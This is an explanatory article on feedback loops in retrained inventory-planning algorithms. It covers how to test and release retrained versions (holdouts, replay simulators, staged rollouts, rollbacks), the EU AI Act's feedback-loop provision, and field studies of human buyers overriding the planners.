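*Recommendation Feedback Loops Shape Urban Income Segregation and Venue Visitation* (2026) simulates restaurant recommendations and compares a retrained algorithm with a control, the same algorithm trained once and then frozen. To find the share of an outcome that retraining adds, it subtracts the frozen algorithm's result from the retrained algorithm's result and divides the difference by the retrained algorithm's result. If items on a retrained planner run out in 12% of weeks and items on a frozen version run out in 10%, retraining accounts for (12 − 10) / 12, or about 17%, of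 the stockouts on the retrained planner.

This comparison combines the benefit of fresh data with the harm of the feedback loop. If demand grows, the frozen version will order too little, so a planner with a serious loop may still look better than the frozen one. A company can separate these effects by stocking some holdout items generously. At 133 units, the example item costs 9.2 a week more than at its best stock level, but its sales capture nearly all of its demand. If the planner's demand estimates for similar items fall while sales of the well-stocked items hold steady, the planner is causing the fall.

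The holdout has to be fairly large. To have an 80% chance of detecting a difference between two stockout rates, p₁ and p₂, at the usual 5% significance level, each group needs about this many item-weeks:

n = 7.85 × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

Telling 12% from 10% takes about 3,800 item-weeks per group (7.85 × (0.1056 + 0.09) / 0.0004), or 148 items for 26 weeks. Telling 11% from 10% takes about 14,700. A jump from 25% to 35%, like the one after the first retraining in the sold-out loop, takes only about 330 to detect.

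These figures hold only if every item-week is independent. In practice, an item that ran out last week is more likely to run out this week. With a correlation of 0.1 between any two weeks of the same item, 26 weeks of data carry only as much information as about 7 independent weeks, and each group needs about 520 items instead of 148. Extending the test hardly helps, because even an endless one would need about 380 items. Items in the same store are correlated too, since one late truck can empty many shelves. A company that assigns whole stores to each group therefore needs enough stores in each group, as well as enough items.

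Choosing the test and control groups at random is worth the effort. *ORPR* (2025) describes a 30-day test at the Chinese retailer JD.com in which managers picked 331 products for a new planner and the researchers matched them with controls that had similar demand and stock turnover. The managers favored products whose automated orders usually went through unchanged, which sensibly reduced the influence of buyers. But the matching can't correct for any other reasons behind the managers' choices, and a month is too short to expose most retraining loops.

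### When the two groups affect each other

A holdout is a fair comparison only if the planner's decisions don't affect it, and in a shop they often do. When one item runs out, some customers buy another instead, and that item may be in the holdout. *Estimating the Stockout-Based Demand Spillover Effect in a Fashion Retail Setting* describes how shoppers who can't find their size may take an adjacent size or another style.

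Suppose two identical brands of pasta share a shelf, one managed by the drifted planner and the other in the holdout. The planner's brand runs out in 51% of weeks, and on average 8.2 customers a week can't buy it. If they all switch to the holdout brand, its stockout rate rises from 25% to about 39%. The gap in stockout rates shrinks from 26 percentage points to 12, so the planner looks much less harmful than it is.

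The same switching exaggerates the gap in sales, because the holdout brand gains the customers that the other brand loses. *A/B Testing Under Stockouts* finds that standard comparisons overestimate effects in this way and proposes a correction that discounts sales according to how customers substitute. Roemheld and Rao (2024), in *Interference Produces False-Positive Pricing Experiments*, studied price tests at the online fashion retailer Zalando, where customers switch between articles with different prices. Their simulations produced a bias of up to 100%, and their experimental data suggested a similar figure. Putting all pasta, or all sizes of a shirt, in the same group removes most of this problem.

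Shared warehouses cause another kind of interference. If a warehouse has 500 units and the planner's stores order 400, the holdout stores can get only 100, however good their rule is. The company can reserve stock for each group or give each group its own warehouses. It could also switch one warehouse back and forth between the planner and the fixed rule, but leftover stock and orders in transit carry over, so it should ignore data from at least one lead time after each switch.

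The groups can also affect each other through training data. *Reducing Symbiosis Bias Through Better A/B Tests of Recommendation Algorithms* (2023) calls this symbiosis bias and reports evidence of it on a recommendation service with millions of users. In an experiment there, two algorithms learned from the same pool of data. One gave its users more recent content, and users of the other, unchanged algorithm began to consume more of it as well.

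Sharing data between planners can make the worse one win a comparison, as Li, Wang and Wang (2025) show in *Choosing the Better Bandit Algorithm under Data Sharing*. Suppose one planner places exploratory orders and a rival always orders what currently looks best. On its own, the rival would get stuck on low stock levels. With shared records, it learns from the other planner's exploratory orders without paying for them, so its costs are lower and it wins. The company then gives it every store, exploration stops, and the rival gets stuck on low stock levels.

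As a simple check, Li and colleagues suggest gradually expanding the use of the apparent winner. If the company's overall results get worse as the winner's share grows, the comparison was probably wrong. Training each planner only on its own group's records prevents the problem but leaves each with less data. A fixed holdout rule doesn't learn, so it can't benefit from the planner's records, but the planner could still benefit from the holdout's records. The company should exclude those records from retraining if it wants to know how the planner would do alone.

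### From alarm to first action

Staff should check the stock records against the shelf before acting on most alarms, because the check is quick and a wrong record can look like several kinds of feedback loop. Reverting to an older version of the planner stops the latest bad orders, but the next retraining will reproduce them if it uses the same uncorrected records.

| Alarm | Likely cause | First action |
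|---|---|---|
| Stockouts well above target, small forecast error | Planner treats sales as demand | Pause retraining and correct for lost sales |
| No sales, but stock on record | Phantom stock | Check the shelf |
| Premium forecast falls without stockouts while cheap stock grows | Customers switch to the cheaper item | Compare premium sales at different levels of cheap stock |
| Planned and realized lead times rise together | Early orders crowd the plant or supplier | Freeze the planned lead time and check work in progress |
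| Orders swing more, but customer demand doesn't | Short forecast window or reaction to other planners | Compare incoming orders with customer demand |
| Estimated β near or above 1 | Strong feedback or a market trend | Pause retraining and change displays for a random half of items |
| Retrained planner costs more than the holdout | Retraining does more harm than good | Check for interference, then return to the fixed rule |
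| Tracking signal beyond its limit, and well-stocked weeks agree | Outside change in demand | Retrain on recent records |

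## Testing a retrained planner before it takes over

When demand really has changed, the company retrains, and somebody must decide whether the new version should start placing orders. A good score on last month's sales isn't enough, because the old version's orders shaped those sales. A careful release has six steps:

| Step | What it can reveal | What it can't reveal |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Check the training data | Hidden demand, wrong stock records | How the new version will change the data |
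| 2. Replay past demand | Bad orders in conditions that have occurred before | Effects of orders on demand or lead times |
| 3. Simulate repeated retraining | Drift over many rounds | Loops that developers left out of the simulator |
| 4. Run silently beside the live version | Broken inputs, extreme recommendations | Any consequence of the new orders |
| 5. Release to a few sites | Real effects on sales and stock | Slow drift, effects that need full scale |
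| 6. Expand or roll back | Effects on suppliers and shared warehouses | The cause of a change, unless a holdout group remains |

### Checking the data and setting some aside

The data check starts with the stockout rate. If the rate is well above target, the company should correct for lost sales before training. Staff should also note the highest stock level in the records.

Developers should also set aside reference data at this stage, a fixed set of records that they never use for retraining. The best choice is well-stocked weeks like those used earlier to check forecast bias. Developers then score every version on the same weeks. If forecasts for those weeks fall from 100 to 97 to 95 over successive versions, a change in the market can't explain the drop, because the weeks are the same. The new versions may still be right about today's demand, so the company needs to add new reference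 weeks regularly and keep the old ones for comparison.

Adding the reference data to the training set would make the test unreliable. It also wouldn't fix the drift, because the proof by Chen and colleagues also applies to planners that mix old data into their training.

### Replaying history

In a replay, developers run the candidate through past weeks as if it had been in charge. *Deep Inventory Management* (Madeka, Torkkola and colleagues, 2022) describes how Amazon used this method to train and test a reinforcement learning planner. The simulator takes each product's past demand and prices from the records. The candidate places its own orders, and the simulator calculates the resulting stock and sales. If customers wanted 130 units in a week when the candidate would have had 120 in stock, the simulator counts 120 sales.

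Replaying past data is a valid test of a retrained planner only if demand, prices and lead times would have been the same whatever the planner ordered, which is not true when there is a feedback loop.

Even without such an effect, the records have to show demand rather than sales. Madeka and colleagues estimate lost sales from visits to product pages. Suppose 1,140 people viewed an item while it was in stock and 114 of them bought it, and another 160 viewed it after it sold out. At the same 10% purchase rate, those 160 would have bought 16, so demand was 130.

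A shop that skips this correction can get a badly misleading result. Suppose its planner has drifted down to 99.6 units, and developers replay the recorded sales as though they were demand:

| Stock level | Weekly cost in the replay | True weekly cost |
|---|---|---|
| 99.6 | 7.8 | 32.3 |
| 113.5 | 21.7 | 25.4 |

No recorded week exceeds 99.6, so every unit above that level looks like waste, and a stock level of 99.6 would score best in the replay.

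### How replay compared with live trials

Madeka and colleagues trained their planner on 104 weeks of data and tested it on 19 later weeks, using 80,000 products. They scored each planner by revenue minus purchase costs, as a share of what a planner with perfect knowledge of the future would have earned. Their planner scored 79%, compared with 65% for a standard newsvendor planner and 74% for a newsvendor planner with a better adjustment for lead times. It scored 21% higher than the standard planner but only 7% higher than the adjusted one.

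Amazon then ran a randomized trial on 10,000 products for 26 weeks. The new planner held about 12% less stock than the existing newsvendor system, give or take 6 percentage points, with no detectable change in revenue. That is a real saving, but it looks quite different from the replay result. Andaz, Eisenach and colleagues (2023), in *Learning an Inventory Control Policy with General Inventory Arrival Dynamics*, report no significant change in revenue minus purchase costs for the same trial. (They put the stock reduction at 15.2%.)

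One reason to expect a gap between replay and live results is that the first simulator assumed suppliers always delivered the full order. Real suppliers may send 75 units of an order for 100, or split it into several shipments. A planner that over-orders would look wasteful in the replay but might do well in practice. Andaz and colleagues added a model that forecasts how much of each order arrives and when. In their replay, a planner trained with this model beat a newsvendor planner by 18%. In two live trials against Amazon's existing system, its gains were 3.5% and 2.7%. The comparison planners may have differed, so these figures don't measure the replay's error exactly, but a company will probably gain less in live use than the replay predicts.

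Wang, Perrault-Joncas and colleagues at Amazon later tested the replay assumption in *Forecasting from Counterfactual Simulator Rollouts* (2026), using a year-long deployment that randomly assigned about 20,000 products to a new planner or the old one. If orders have no effect on demand or lead times, both groups should have the same average demand and lead times. Average prices and purchase costs did not differ significantly between the groups, but demand and lead times did.

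Wang and colleagues describe the differences as small and the assumption as approximately true. Some of the demand difference could come from errors in estimating lost sales, since the two groups probably ran out of stock at different times. But small effects deserve attention when a company retrains repeatedly, because each version can add to the last one's error.

The same study shows why a simulator needs to be checked on more than sales. The company sold almost exactly one unit for each unit of simulated sales, but it ordered only about 0.7 units for each unit ordered in the simulation. Changes made to orders after the planner had placed them may explain the gap.

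### Orders unlike any in the records

Past records also can't show how an untried decision would turn out. *Outbound Modeling for Inventory Management* (Savorgnan, Ghai and colleagues, 2025) gives an example with two warehouses. The old planner keeps 10 units in New York and none in Los Angeles. When 4 customers in Los Angeles place orders, the company ships from New York at high cost and has 6 units left there. A new planner would put 5 units in each city, ship locally and finish with 5 in New York and 1 in Los Angeles. A model trained only on the old records has no examples of local shipments from Los Angeles, so its estimate of their cost is a guess.

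Moving the stock also changes demand, because customers are more likely to buy when delivery is faster. Savorgnan and colleagues propose replaying individual page views instead of total demand. For each view, the company's systems calculate the delivery date the new stock placement would allow, and a model estimates whether the customer would then have bought. Suppose 100 of 1,000 visitors bought with two-day delivery, and the purchase rate with next-day delivery is 14%. The replay keeps the original 100 buyers and counts about 4.4% of the other 900 as buyers too, which adds 40 sales. The method needs past data on both delivery speeds to estimate the 14%.

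Some conditions have hardly varied. *Neural Coordination and Capacity Control for Inventory Management* (2024) points out that a company with ten thousand products has ten thousand demand histories but only one history of how full its warehouses were. Supplier response is a similar problem. JD.com's simulator, described in *ORPR*, replays past deliveries with their original delays, so a candidate planner that doubled every order would get its goods with no extra delay.

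A simulator that includes the new planner's behavior can provide better training data for forecasts than old records, even if it is imperfect. In a second deployment, which covered about 100,000 products for three months, Wang and colleagues forecast the total volume of goods arriving at warehouses. Their model was wrong by 25–28% on average when trained on earlier planners' records, but by 9–15% when trained on simulated orders from the new planner.

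### Retraining the candidate on its own output

One round of retraining is too short a test. In the sold-out loop, the first retraining raises the weekly cost by less than 5%, and a live trial would need about 6,000 item-weeks in each group to detect that reliably, even if all weeks were independent. By the time the loop settles at 99.6, the cost has risen by 27% and about 230 item-weeks would be enough, but the shop has already been losing money for months.

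A simulator can run through those months in minutes:

1. Developers choose the true demand, such as an average of 100 with a standard deviation of 20, and keep it constant.
2. The candidate places orders for as many weeks as the company normally leaves between retrainings.
3. The simulator returns only what a real shop would record: sales, stockout flags and deliveries.
4. Developers retrain the candidate on those records with the same code they use in production.
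5. They repeat steps 2 to 4 and compare each version's stock level with the best one, which they can calculate because they chose the demand.

Since demand never changes, any lasting trend in the orders is drift caused by the planner itself. Chen and colleagues set up their cloud computing simulation similarly, using the true demand only for scoring. They note that fixed test sets can't show whether a planner escapes this kind of loop.

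The number of rounds needed depends on the strength of the feedback, β. Covering 90% of the distance to the stable point takes 5 rounds when β is 0.6 and 22 when it is 0.9. Developers should start some runs too high and others too low, because a planner can recover from one error and stay stuck in the other. They also need runs in which demand changes, since a planner that never adjusts its orders would pass the constant-demand test.

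The simulator can produce only the loops that developers put into it. If customers in the simulator don't respond to larger displays, the display loop won't appear. A company that doesn't know its β can try 0, 0.3, 0.6 and 0.9 and see at which value the planner starts to behave badly. Lead times that grow with orders, customers who switch brands and unrecorded losses of stock need separate runs.

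### Running silently beside the live version

Next, the candidate runs in shadow mode, where it receives live data and makes recommendations, but the company carries out only the live version's orders. This is an easy way to catch a missing price feed or a confusion between cases and single units. It can't reveal a feedback loop, because the candidate's recommendations don't affect the data it receives.

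Silent running can also make a sensible candidate appear to order too much. Suppose demand is exactly 100 units every week, the live version restocks to 114 and the candidate would restock to 134. Each Monday 14 units are left, so the live version orders 100 and the candidate recommends 120. In the log, the candidate appears to need 20% more goods every week. If it were in charge, it would order 120 once and 100 from then on, because the extra 20 units would still be in stock. Staff should therefore compare target stock levels, or keep a running calculation of the stock the candidate would have had.

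### From a few sites to all of them

The Chinese retailer Alibaba released its reinforcement learning planner, DeepStock, in stages, using a different comparison at each stage (Xie, Hao and colleagues, 2026, *DeepStock*). Alibaba aims to retrain the planner every month and a half on the latest 90 days of data. When an item sells out, Alibaba uses the time of the stockout to estimate the missing demand, which should weaken the most familiar feedback loop.

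In July 2024 DeepStock began managing 10% of imported products. Compared with the other 90%, these products' stockout rate fell by 0.83% and the average time goods stayed in stock fell by 9.5 days. But Alibaba had picked products with serious problems, and some of them would probably have improved anyway.

In April 2025 Alibaba expanded DeepStock to all imported products and 87% of domestic ones. To estimate the benefit, it simulated what the old planners would have done that month, using the actual lead times. Under DeepStock, time in stock was 1 day shorter for imported products and 2 days shorter for domestic ones, with no distinguishable difference in stockouts. Alibaba put the saving in capital costs at about 13.3 million yuan a year. This comparison is a replay, so it assumes that suppliers would have delivered just as quickly under the old planners. For imported products, the reduction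 in time in stock was 9.5 days in the hand-picked pilot but only 1 day after the expansion, which shows that such a pilot is a poor guide to results across the full range.

The last comparison covered retraining. In July and August 2025, imported goods spent 20% less time in stock than a year earlier, and stockouts were reportedly not noticeably worse. Xie and colleagues acknowledge that other changes between the two years could have contributed. Two months also include only one or two retrainings, too few to rule out slow drift. By October 2025, DeepStock managed all of the more than one million product-warehouse combinations, so no products remained on the old planners for a longer comparison.

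A small trial can miss feedback loops that appear only when many shops use the new planner. Suppose 100 shops each sell 100 units a week, all from one supplier that makes 10,000 units a week. A new version of the planner assumes a longer lead time and orders 104 extra units per shop. In a trial at 5 shops, the supplier receives orders for 520 extra units, about 5% of a week's output, which barely affects its deliveries. At all 100 shops, the extra orders total 10,400 units, more than a week's output, and cause the longer lead time that the planner assumed. The company should therefore expand the release in several steps and check the supplier's backlog at each one.

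Each step also has to last long enough to show the results of the new version's orders. With a two-week lead time, goods ordered on the first Monday arrive two weeks later, and the shop has that week's sales figures a week after that. By then it has placed three orders under the new version. The effect of retraining takes at least one more retraining cycle to appear, and the trial sites must supply a large share of the new training data. If 95% of the data come from sites on the old version, most of the feedback loop's effect won't be visible until the full release.

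### Limits on how far one version can move orders

A cap on changes gives staff time to catch a bad version, but it can miss drift if it compares each version only with the previous one. In the sold-out loop, successive retrainings lower the stock target by 5.1%, 2.6% and 1.6%. A cap of 6% per version would never take effect, even though the target eventually falls by 12%. A faster loop that lowered the target by 5% each time would reduce it by 40% after ten versions without reaching the cap.

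The company should therefore also compare each target with the last level that a person reviewed. If the limit is 10%, the sold-out loop reaches it after the fourth retraining, when the target is 102.1. A breach should prompt a review rather than an automatic rejection, because demand may really have fallen.

The design of the planner can also discourage extreme orders. DeepStock sets a base-stock level from past and forecast demand instead of choosing an order size directly. In Alibaba's tests on later data, with a version that lacked this structure, the share of days out of stock was 10.1 percentage points higher and goods stayed in stock 6.1 days longer. But Xie and colleagues note that the neural network could in principle learn to undo the structure, so the structure doesn't replace a firm limit.

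### Rolling back when goods are already on the way

Restoring the old software takes minutes, but it doesn't undo the orders the faulty version has already placed. Suppose the correct target for an item with a two-week lead time is 323 units, counting stock on order, and a faulty version has raised it to 427. The company restores the old version a week later, after customers have bought 100 units. Stock and open orders still total 327, so the old version orders nothing that week and, after another 100 sales, 96 units the next. The company works off its surplus, but its supplier gets no order for a week and may cut production.

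A version that orders too little is harder to reverse. If it lowers the target to 223, the total falls to 123 after another week of sales, and the old version, once restored, immediately orders 200. Those goods take two weeks to arrive. Until then, the shop can only move stock from other sites or pay for faster delivery.

A rollback plan needs a list of open orders, the last date on which the company can cancel each one, and the sites that could take or supply stock. Somebody should also review the old version's first orders before they go out, because it has never dealt with stock levels as high or low as those the faulty version left. The company should mark the affected weeks in its records. Otherwise, at the next retraining, the planner may learn to treat the faulty version's stockouts, and the emergency deliveries that followed, as normal.

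### What the EU AI Act requires

Article 15(4) of the EU AI Act addresses feedback loops, but only in high-risk AI systems that keep learning after release. Developers of these systems must eliminate, or reduce as far as possible, the risk that biased outputs influence future inputs, and must counter any such feedback loops with suitable measures. The article doesn't prescribe a particular test, though a simulation of repeated retraining would be natural evidence of compliance.

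Most stock planners fall outside the Act's high-risk class. Annex III lists high-risk uses in areas such as employment, education, credit and law enforcement, and ordering goods for a shop isn't among them. A planner that also manages people might qualify, because the annex includes systems that monitor and evaluate workers or assign work based on individual behavior or personal traits. For example, a warehouse planner might give the heaviest orders to workers it has rated as slow, which would worsen their times and lead the next version to rate them lower still. Software that directs gas, water, electricity or road traffic could also qualify if it serves as a safety component. A company that builds a high-risk system for its own use can have the same duties as a software vendor.

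These duties don't apply yet. Amendments that took effect in July 2026 moved the start date for Annex III systems from August 2, 2026 to December 2, 2027, according to the law firm Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026). Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* says the new date covers sections 1 to 3 of the Act's Chapter III, which include Article 15. For high-risk AI built into regulated products, the start date is August 2, 2028, according to Garrigues' *AI Digital Omnibus Regulation has been published*.

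## When human overrides improve orders and when they make them worse

Even a planner that passes every test will recommend some bad orders, so most companies let buyers override it. Overrides raised profits in one large field experiment and lowered them in another. They tend to help when buyers know something missing from the planner's data, such as a promotion next month, and to do harm when buyers react to random swings in sales or follow an old habit.

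### Two experiments with spare parts

*Field Experiment on the Profit Implications of Merchants' Discretionary Power* (Kesavan and Kushwaha, 2020) studied a retailer of replacement car parts. Its planner recommended removing certain products from certain stores, and buyers could override it and keep them. For each of 4,397 products, the retailer followed the planner in about 15% of those stores, chosen at random, and let the buyers decide in the rest. The buyers' overrides reduced profitability by 5.77%. The overrides lost money on mature and declining products but made money on products whose sales were still growing.

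A later experiment at a spare parts chain had the opposite overall result. *Profit Implications of Judgmental Adjustments to Forecast Inputs* (Kesavan, Kushwaha and Steele, 2025) compared products that the planner managed alone with products for which buyers could change the demand forecast before the planner used it. Profits were 4.92% higher when buyers could change the forecast.

The two experiments tested different kinds of override. In the first, buyers could only overrule the planner by keeping products it would have dropped, and many of those were probably past their peak. They also made the final decision, whereas in the second they changed the forecast and the planner did the remaining calculations. A buyer may correctly expect demand for the item in the earlier examples to rise from 100 to 120 but not work out that the shop now needs 133.5 units.

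Language models have a similar weakness. In the simulations by Baek and colleagues, when lead times were fixed, the best results came when the model estimated demand and a formula set the order. When some orders never arrived, this arrangement scored 0.218 because the formula kept counting the missing goods. A model that saw the formula's recommendation and made the final decision scored 0.385. Neither spare parts experiment compared the two arrangements directly, so the same may not be true of human buyers.

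The gains in the later experiment came from a small share of the 17,476 products. According to its web appendix, the 10% of products that earned the most in the previous year accounted for 66% of the total gain, and the top 30% accounted for 107%. The second figure exceeds 100% because overrides lost money on some products that earned little. The retailer could therefore have made slightly more by letting its 24 buyers review only the top 30%.

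As in the first experiment, the buyers' changes helped most with growing products, where they reduced the average squared error of the forecasts by about 60%. They made almost no difference for established products. Profits also rose on products from large suppliers, although those forecasts did not become clearly more accurate. A company that judged its buyers by forecast accuracy alone would have missed this gain.

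Buyers can help with new products but still override far too often. FM magazine's *How human intervention can improve predictive analytics’ performance* describes a study of one product category at a car parts retailer, where managers overrode 48% of the planner's stocking recommendations. They were probably wrong to override in 38% of all decisions, or about four in five overrides. In about 10% of decisions, they didn't override when doing so could have improved the result. Their judgment was more valuable for new products and those with volatile demand, where past sales are a poor guide.

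### How much a buyer has to know

Every override adds some error of its own, so a buyer with a little real information can still make a forecast worse. Kesavan, Kushwaha and Steele derive the condition for an improvement. If the buyer's changes average about zero, then:

new error variance = old error variance + variance of the changes − 2 × covariance between the changes made and the changes needed

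The change needed is the difference between actual demand and the planner's forecast. Suppose the planner's errors have a standard deviation of 10 units, and so do the buyer's changes. The result depends on how closely the changes match what was needed:

| Buyer | Correlation between changes made and needed | Standard deviation of errors after the changes |
|---|---|---|
| Reacts to noise | 0 | 14.1 |
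| Has weak information | 0.3 | 11.8 |
| Breaks even | 0.5 | 10.0 |
| Has good information | 0.8 | 6.3 |

The buyer with weak information does harm because her changes are too large. If she made each change only 30% as big, the standard deviation of the errors would fall to 9.5, slightly lower than with the planner alone.

The buyers in the later experiment easily met the condition. Their changes added 2,361 to the error variance, but the information in them removed 4,130, so the variance fell by about 1,770.

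### Small changes, large changes and optimism

*Effective forecasting and judgmental adjustments* (Fildes, Goodwin and colleagues, 2009) examined more than 60,000 forecasts from four companies where staff could change the software's forecasts. Large changes tended to improve accuracy, while small ones often reduced it. *Good and Bad Judgment in Forecasting* (Fildes and Goodwin, 2007) suggests that forecasters make large changes only with good reason, because a large mistake could get them into trouble with senior managers. They seemed to make many small changes mainly to show that they had done some work. At one food manufacturer, staff changed 91% of forecasts.

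An earlier paper by the same team, *Producing more efficient demand forecasts* (2006), measured how often staff changed a forecast in the right direction. At the three manufacturers in the study, 55% of small upward changes were in the right direction, barely better than chance, compared with 74% of large ones. Downward changes were right more often, at 63% for small changes and 79% for large ones. Fildes and Goodwin blame optimism, particularly about promotions and price cuts. Overall, the manufacturers' changes reduced the average percentage error by 3.6 points. The reduction would have been more than 20 points if they had allowed only downward changes.

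This figure alone doesn't justify such a ban, because percentage errors exaggerate the harm done by high forecasts. If sales are 50 units, a forecast of 200 is wrong by 300%, but a forecast that is too low can't be wrong by more than 100%. After upward changes, the manufacturers' average error rose from 29.1% to 39.6%, but the median error fell from 20.2% to 17.6%, so a minority of extreme overestimates caused most of the increase in the average. Forecasting slightly too high can also cost less than forecasting slightly too low. For the item in the earlier examples, 20 surplus units cost 20, while 20 missing units cost 60.

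At the fourth company, a retailer, the forecasters' upward changes raised the average error from 32% to 65%. Fildes and Goodwin found that these forecasters were often estimating a level that demand would rarely exceed, so that the shops wouldn't run out. This is sensible when setting stock but risky when correcting a forecast, because the planner may add its own safety stock. If a buyer raises the example item's forecast from 100 to 113.5 to be safe and the planner then adds another 13.5, the shop will hold 127 units.

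People also make changes when they have no extra information. Fildes and colleagues cite laboratory studies in which participants saw patterns in random data and adjusted good forecasts to fit them. In one, by Lim and O'Connor, participants kept doing this even though a display showed that the changes were reducing accuracy and costing them money. Showing buyers their results may therefore not be enough to stop harmful overrides.

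### Old habits and missing costs

Some overrides result from a difference in goals. At the fashion chain Zara, a pricing tool recommends discounts during clearance sales, and each country's manager can override it. A 2008 pilot in two countries increased clearance revenue by 5.8%, but *Believing in Analytics* (Caro and Sáez de Tejada Cuenca, 2023) reports that managers often ignored the tool when Zara introduced it more widely. In the winter 2010 sales, managers accepted 61.0% of recommendations in countries where Zara owned the stores and 46.4% in franchise countries.

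Zara paid its managers according to revenue, so they had a good reason to follow a pricing tool designed to maximize it. But they kept cutting prices whenever stock seemed unlikely to sell out by the end of the sale, as they had before the tool arrived. The median recommended price cut was zero, while the median cut managers made was 19.9%. They were more likely to override the tool when a product would take longer to sell out, even though leaving some stock unsold can bring in more money overall.

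Zara then added the revenue measure that the tool was maximizing to the managers' screens, but this had no significant effect on how often they followed the tool. After Zara also added a reference point, acceptance in franchise countries rose by 9.5 percentage points. The reference point probably helped managers judge whether a revenue figure was good or bad.

In the study of car parts stocking, the problem with overrides was a conflict of interest rather than a habit. Independent store owners wanted to tie up less cash in stock, and the retailer's managers tended to give in. The managers' overrides were downward 37% of the time for independent stores, compared with 7% for company-owned stores. These reductions often kept out products that would probably have sold.

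But an override that looks like a mistake may reflect a real cost that the planner leaves out. *Ordering Behavior in Retail Stores and Implications for Automated Replenishment* (van Donselaar et al., 2010) studied 19,417 item-store combinations at a supermarket chain. Managers consistently changed the automated orders, often bringing them forward. The researchers then built a method that learned from these changes, and it spread the work of handling deliveries more evenly than the managers did, with about as much stock. The managers had a good reason to override the planner, but the company could get more of the benefit by improving it.

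Alibaba's warehouse software tells workers which box to use and in what order to pack the items. Sun, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *Predicting Human Discretion to Adjust Algorithmic Prescription*, found that workers departed from these instructions for 5.8% of packages, and that these departures increased packing time. Sometimes a worker knew a better way to pack the items, and sometimes the instructions were too complicated to follow easily.

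The researchers designed an algorithm that predicts such departures and adjusts the instructions in advance. They randomly assigned orders to the new or old algorithm. Sun and colleagues report that, among the packages the new algorithm targeted, the share that workers moved to a larger box fell from 29.5% to 23.8%, and average packing time fell by 4.5%. The algorithm could save Alibaba more than $2.6 million a year, according to *New algorithm predicts and adjusts to human decision-making* (Miller, 2020). A packer can see at once whether the items fit, but a buyer may wait weeks to find out whether an order was right, so a company would have more trouble telling good ordering overrides from bad ones.

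### Panic, slow sellers and misplaced attention

Alibaba has also compared algorithms with human buyers in replenishment. In *AI vs. Human Buyers*, Liu, Lin and colleagues (2023) found that there were fewer stockouts and less stock when algorithms had the final say than when buyers could ignore recommendations. During COVID-19 lockdowns, the buyers placed much larger orders.

Chicago Booth's *When Retail Buyers Panic, A.I. Keeps Calm* reports that buyers who feared a shortage placed larger orders, yet their products sold out more often. Suppliers took longer to deliver large orders, which made the shortage worse. One of the algorithms estimated how suppliers would respond. It might predict, for example, that doubling an order would lengthen the lead time by 30% and reduce the share delivered by 20%. A planner without such an estimate could easily have made the same mistake as the buyers.

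The researchers estimated that for goods with $10 million in daily sales, the simpler algorithm could add $19 million a year to profits (about 0.5% of sales) and the one that modeled suppliers could add $31 million (about 0.8%). Three of the four researchers worked for Alibaba. The algorithms were best suited to slow-moving goods, so the results are weaker evidence for best sellers. Alibaba's buyers still handled products with frequent promotions, and they could learn things from suppliers that weren't in any dataset.

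Convenience store managers shared the work with their planner less formally. In *Replenishment Recommendation in Convenience Stores*, Li, Wang and Xu (2025) worked with a chain that introduced a simple moving-average planner in some of its stores. Service levels improved by 2.9% without extra stock, and managers spent 36.5% less time on ordering each day. Managers often ordered popular items early or in larger quantities because they expected increases in demand that the planner hadn't detected. They tended to postpone orders for slow sellers, fearing the goods would sit on the shelf.

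That result compares a planner and a manager working together with a manager alone, so it doesn't show whether the stores would have done better if managers had accepted every recommendation. Sales and revenue did not change measurably, so the early orders for popular items met little extra demand, if any.

Managers may not know when the planner needs their help. *The Value of Auto-Replenishment* describes a "compliance trap" in another account of store managers using automated ordering. They overrode the planner more when its forecasts were precise and followed it more when demand was hard to predict. The stocking managers in the car parts study were somewhat better at choosing when to override, but their odds of overriding were only 10% higher for a brand new product than for a five-year-old one. A company therefore shouldn't rely on managers alone to find the products that need review.

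### Making the final decision or giving occasional guidance

In the classroom game described near the start, Baek and colleagues found that people improved on a language model's orders when they made the final decision (0.534 against 0.482), but not when they could only guide the model every four periods (0.464). Much like good buyers, the participants helped by using information the model had missed or misread.

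Missing deliveries are the clearest example. In one of the three games, some orders never arrived, but the formula still counted them as stock on the way. Suppose the target for stock on the shelf and on order is 323 units. The shop has 100 on the shelf and 200 on order, which the supplier has lost. The formula recommends ordering 23 units, when the shop needs 223. The language model sometimes detected such losses and sometimes repeated the formula's mistake. In the later part of this game, participants ordered more than the model recommended.

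They also ordered fewer blazers in summer and more as autumn approached. In all three games, they often departed most from the recommendation just after demand jumped. Some of those overrides may have been overreactions to noise, but on average participants' overrides raised the score.

An average improvement could come from weak players copying the model while strong players ignored it. Baek and colleagues tested for this by comparing the full range of scores. Suppose 60% of people would score below a certain level even if they took the better of their own result and the model's. If only 20% score below that level when they work with the model, at least 40% must have done better than both results. By this method, at least 30% to 60% of participants, depending on the game, did better with the model than either could have done alone. However, the average gain per person was clearly positive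 in only one of the three games.

Periodic guidance may have worked poorly because a lost order or sudden change in demand sometimes needs a response in less than four periods. Baek and colleagues warn that stronger models or better ways of giving guidance could narrow or reverse the difference.

More importantly, the game had no hidden demand. Buyers at the supermarket chain discussed earlier were more likely to cut an order after a stockout, so people whose overrides improve orders when demand is visible may make them worse when it is hidden.

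### Effects on the next version

Nearly all of these studies measure the immediate result of an override, but overrides also change the records that the planner's next version learns from. An override can therefore improve this week's orders and make later orders worse after retraining, or the reverse.

Suppose a planner sets stock at the 75th percentile of recorded weekly sales and correctly stocks 113.5 units of the example item. For half a year, a cautious buyer cuts this to 105. Shortages and leftovers then cost an average of 27.9 a week instead of 25.4, so a study of that period would measure a loss of about 65. But if the company then retrains the planner on sales capped at 105, the planner will probably choose 105 itself, just as the percentile planner described earlier stayed at 90. The error then costs another 130 over the next year, even if the buyer makes no further changes.

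An override that raises an order can be worth more than it seems. If the planner's recommendations have drifted too low, a buyer who orders well above them is in effect placing an exploratory order, which helps the company learn about demand. A study of single decisions would count the extra cost but not the value of that information.

By keeping products in stores, the buyers preserved a source of sales data that could prove the planner wrong. The 5.77% loss in the first spare parts experiment does not include this benefit either.

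To measure the full effect of overrides, a company would have to allow them for a random half of its product groups and train a separate planner on each half's records for several rounds. None of these studies reports such a test. Their results are probably most reliable for mature products, because a few more weeks of data add little to years of sales from many stores. For a new product, the first few orders produce most of the evidence for the planner's next version, so a buyer's early overrides could strongly affect what it learns.

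## Designing human override and recording it for retraining

Buyers can improve only the orders they look at, so a company first has to decide which orders reach them. Suppose a planner places 10,000 orders a day and a buyer needs three minutes to check one properly:

| Review method | Hours a day | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Approve every order | 500 | Errors that hurried buyers wave through |
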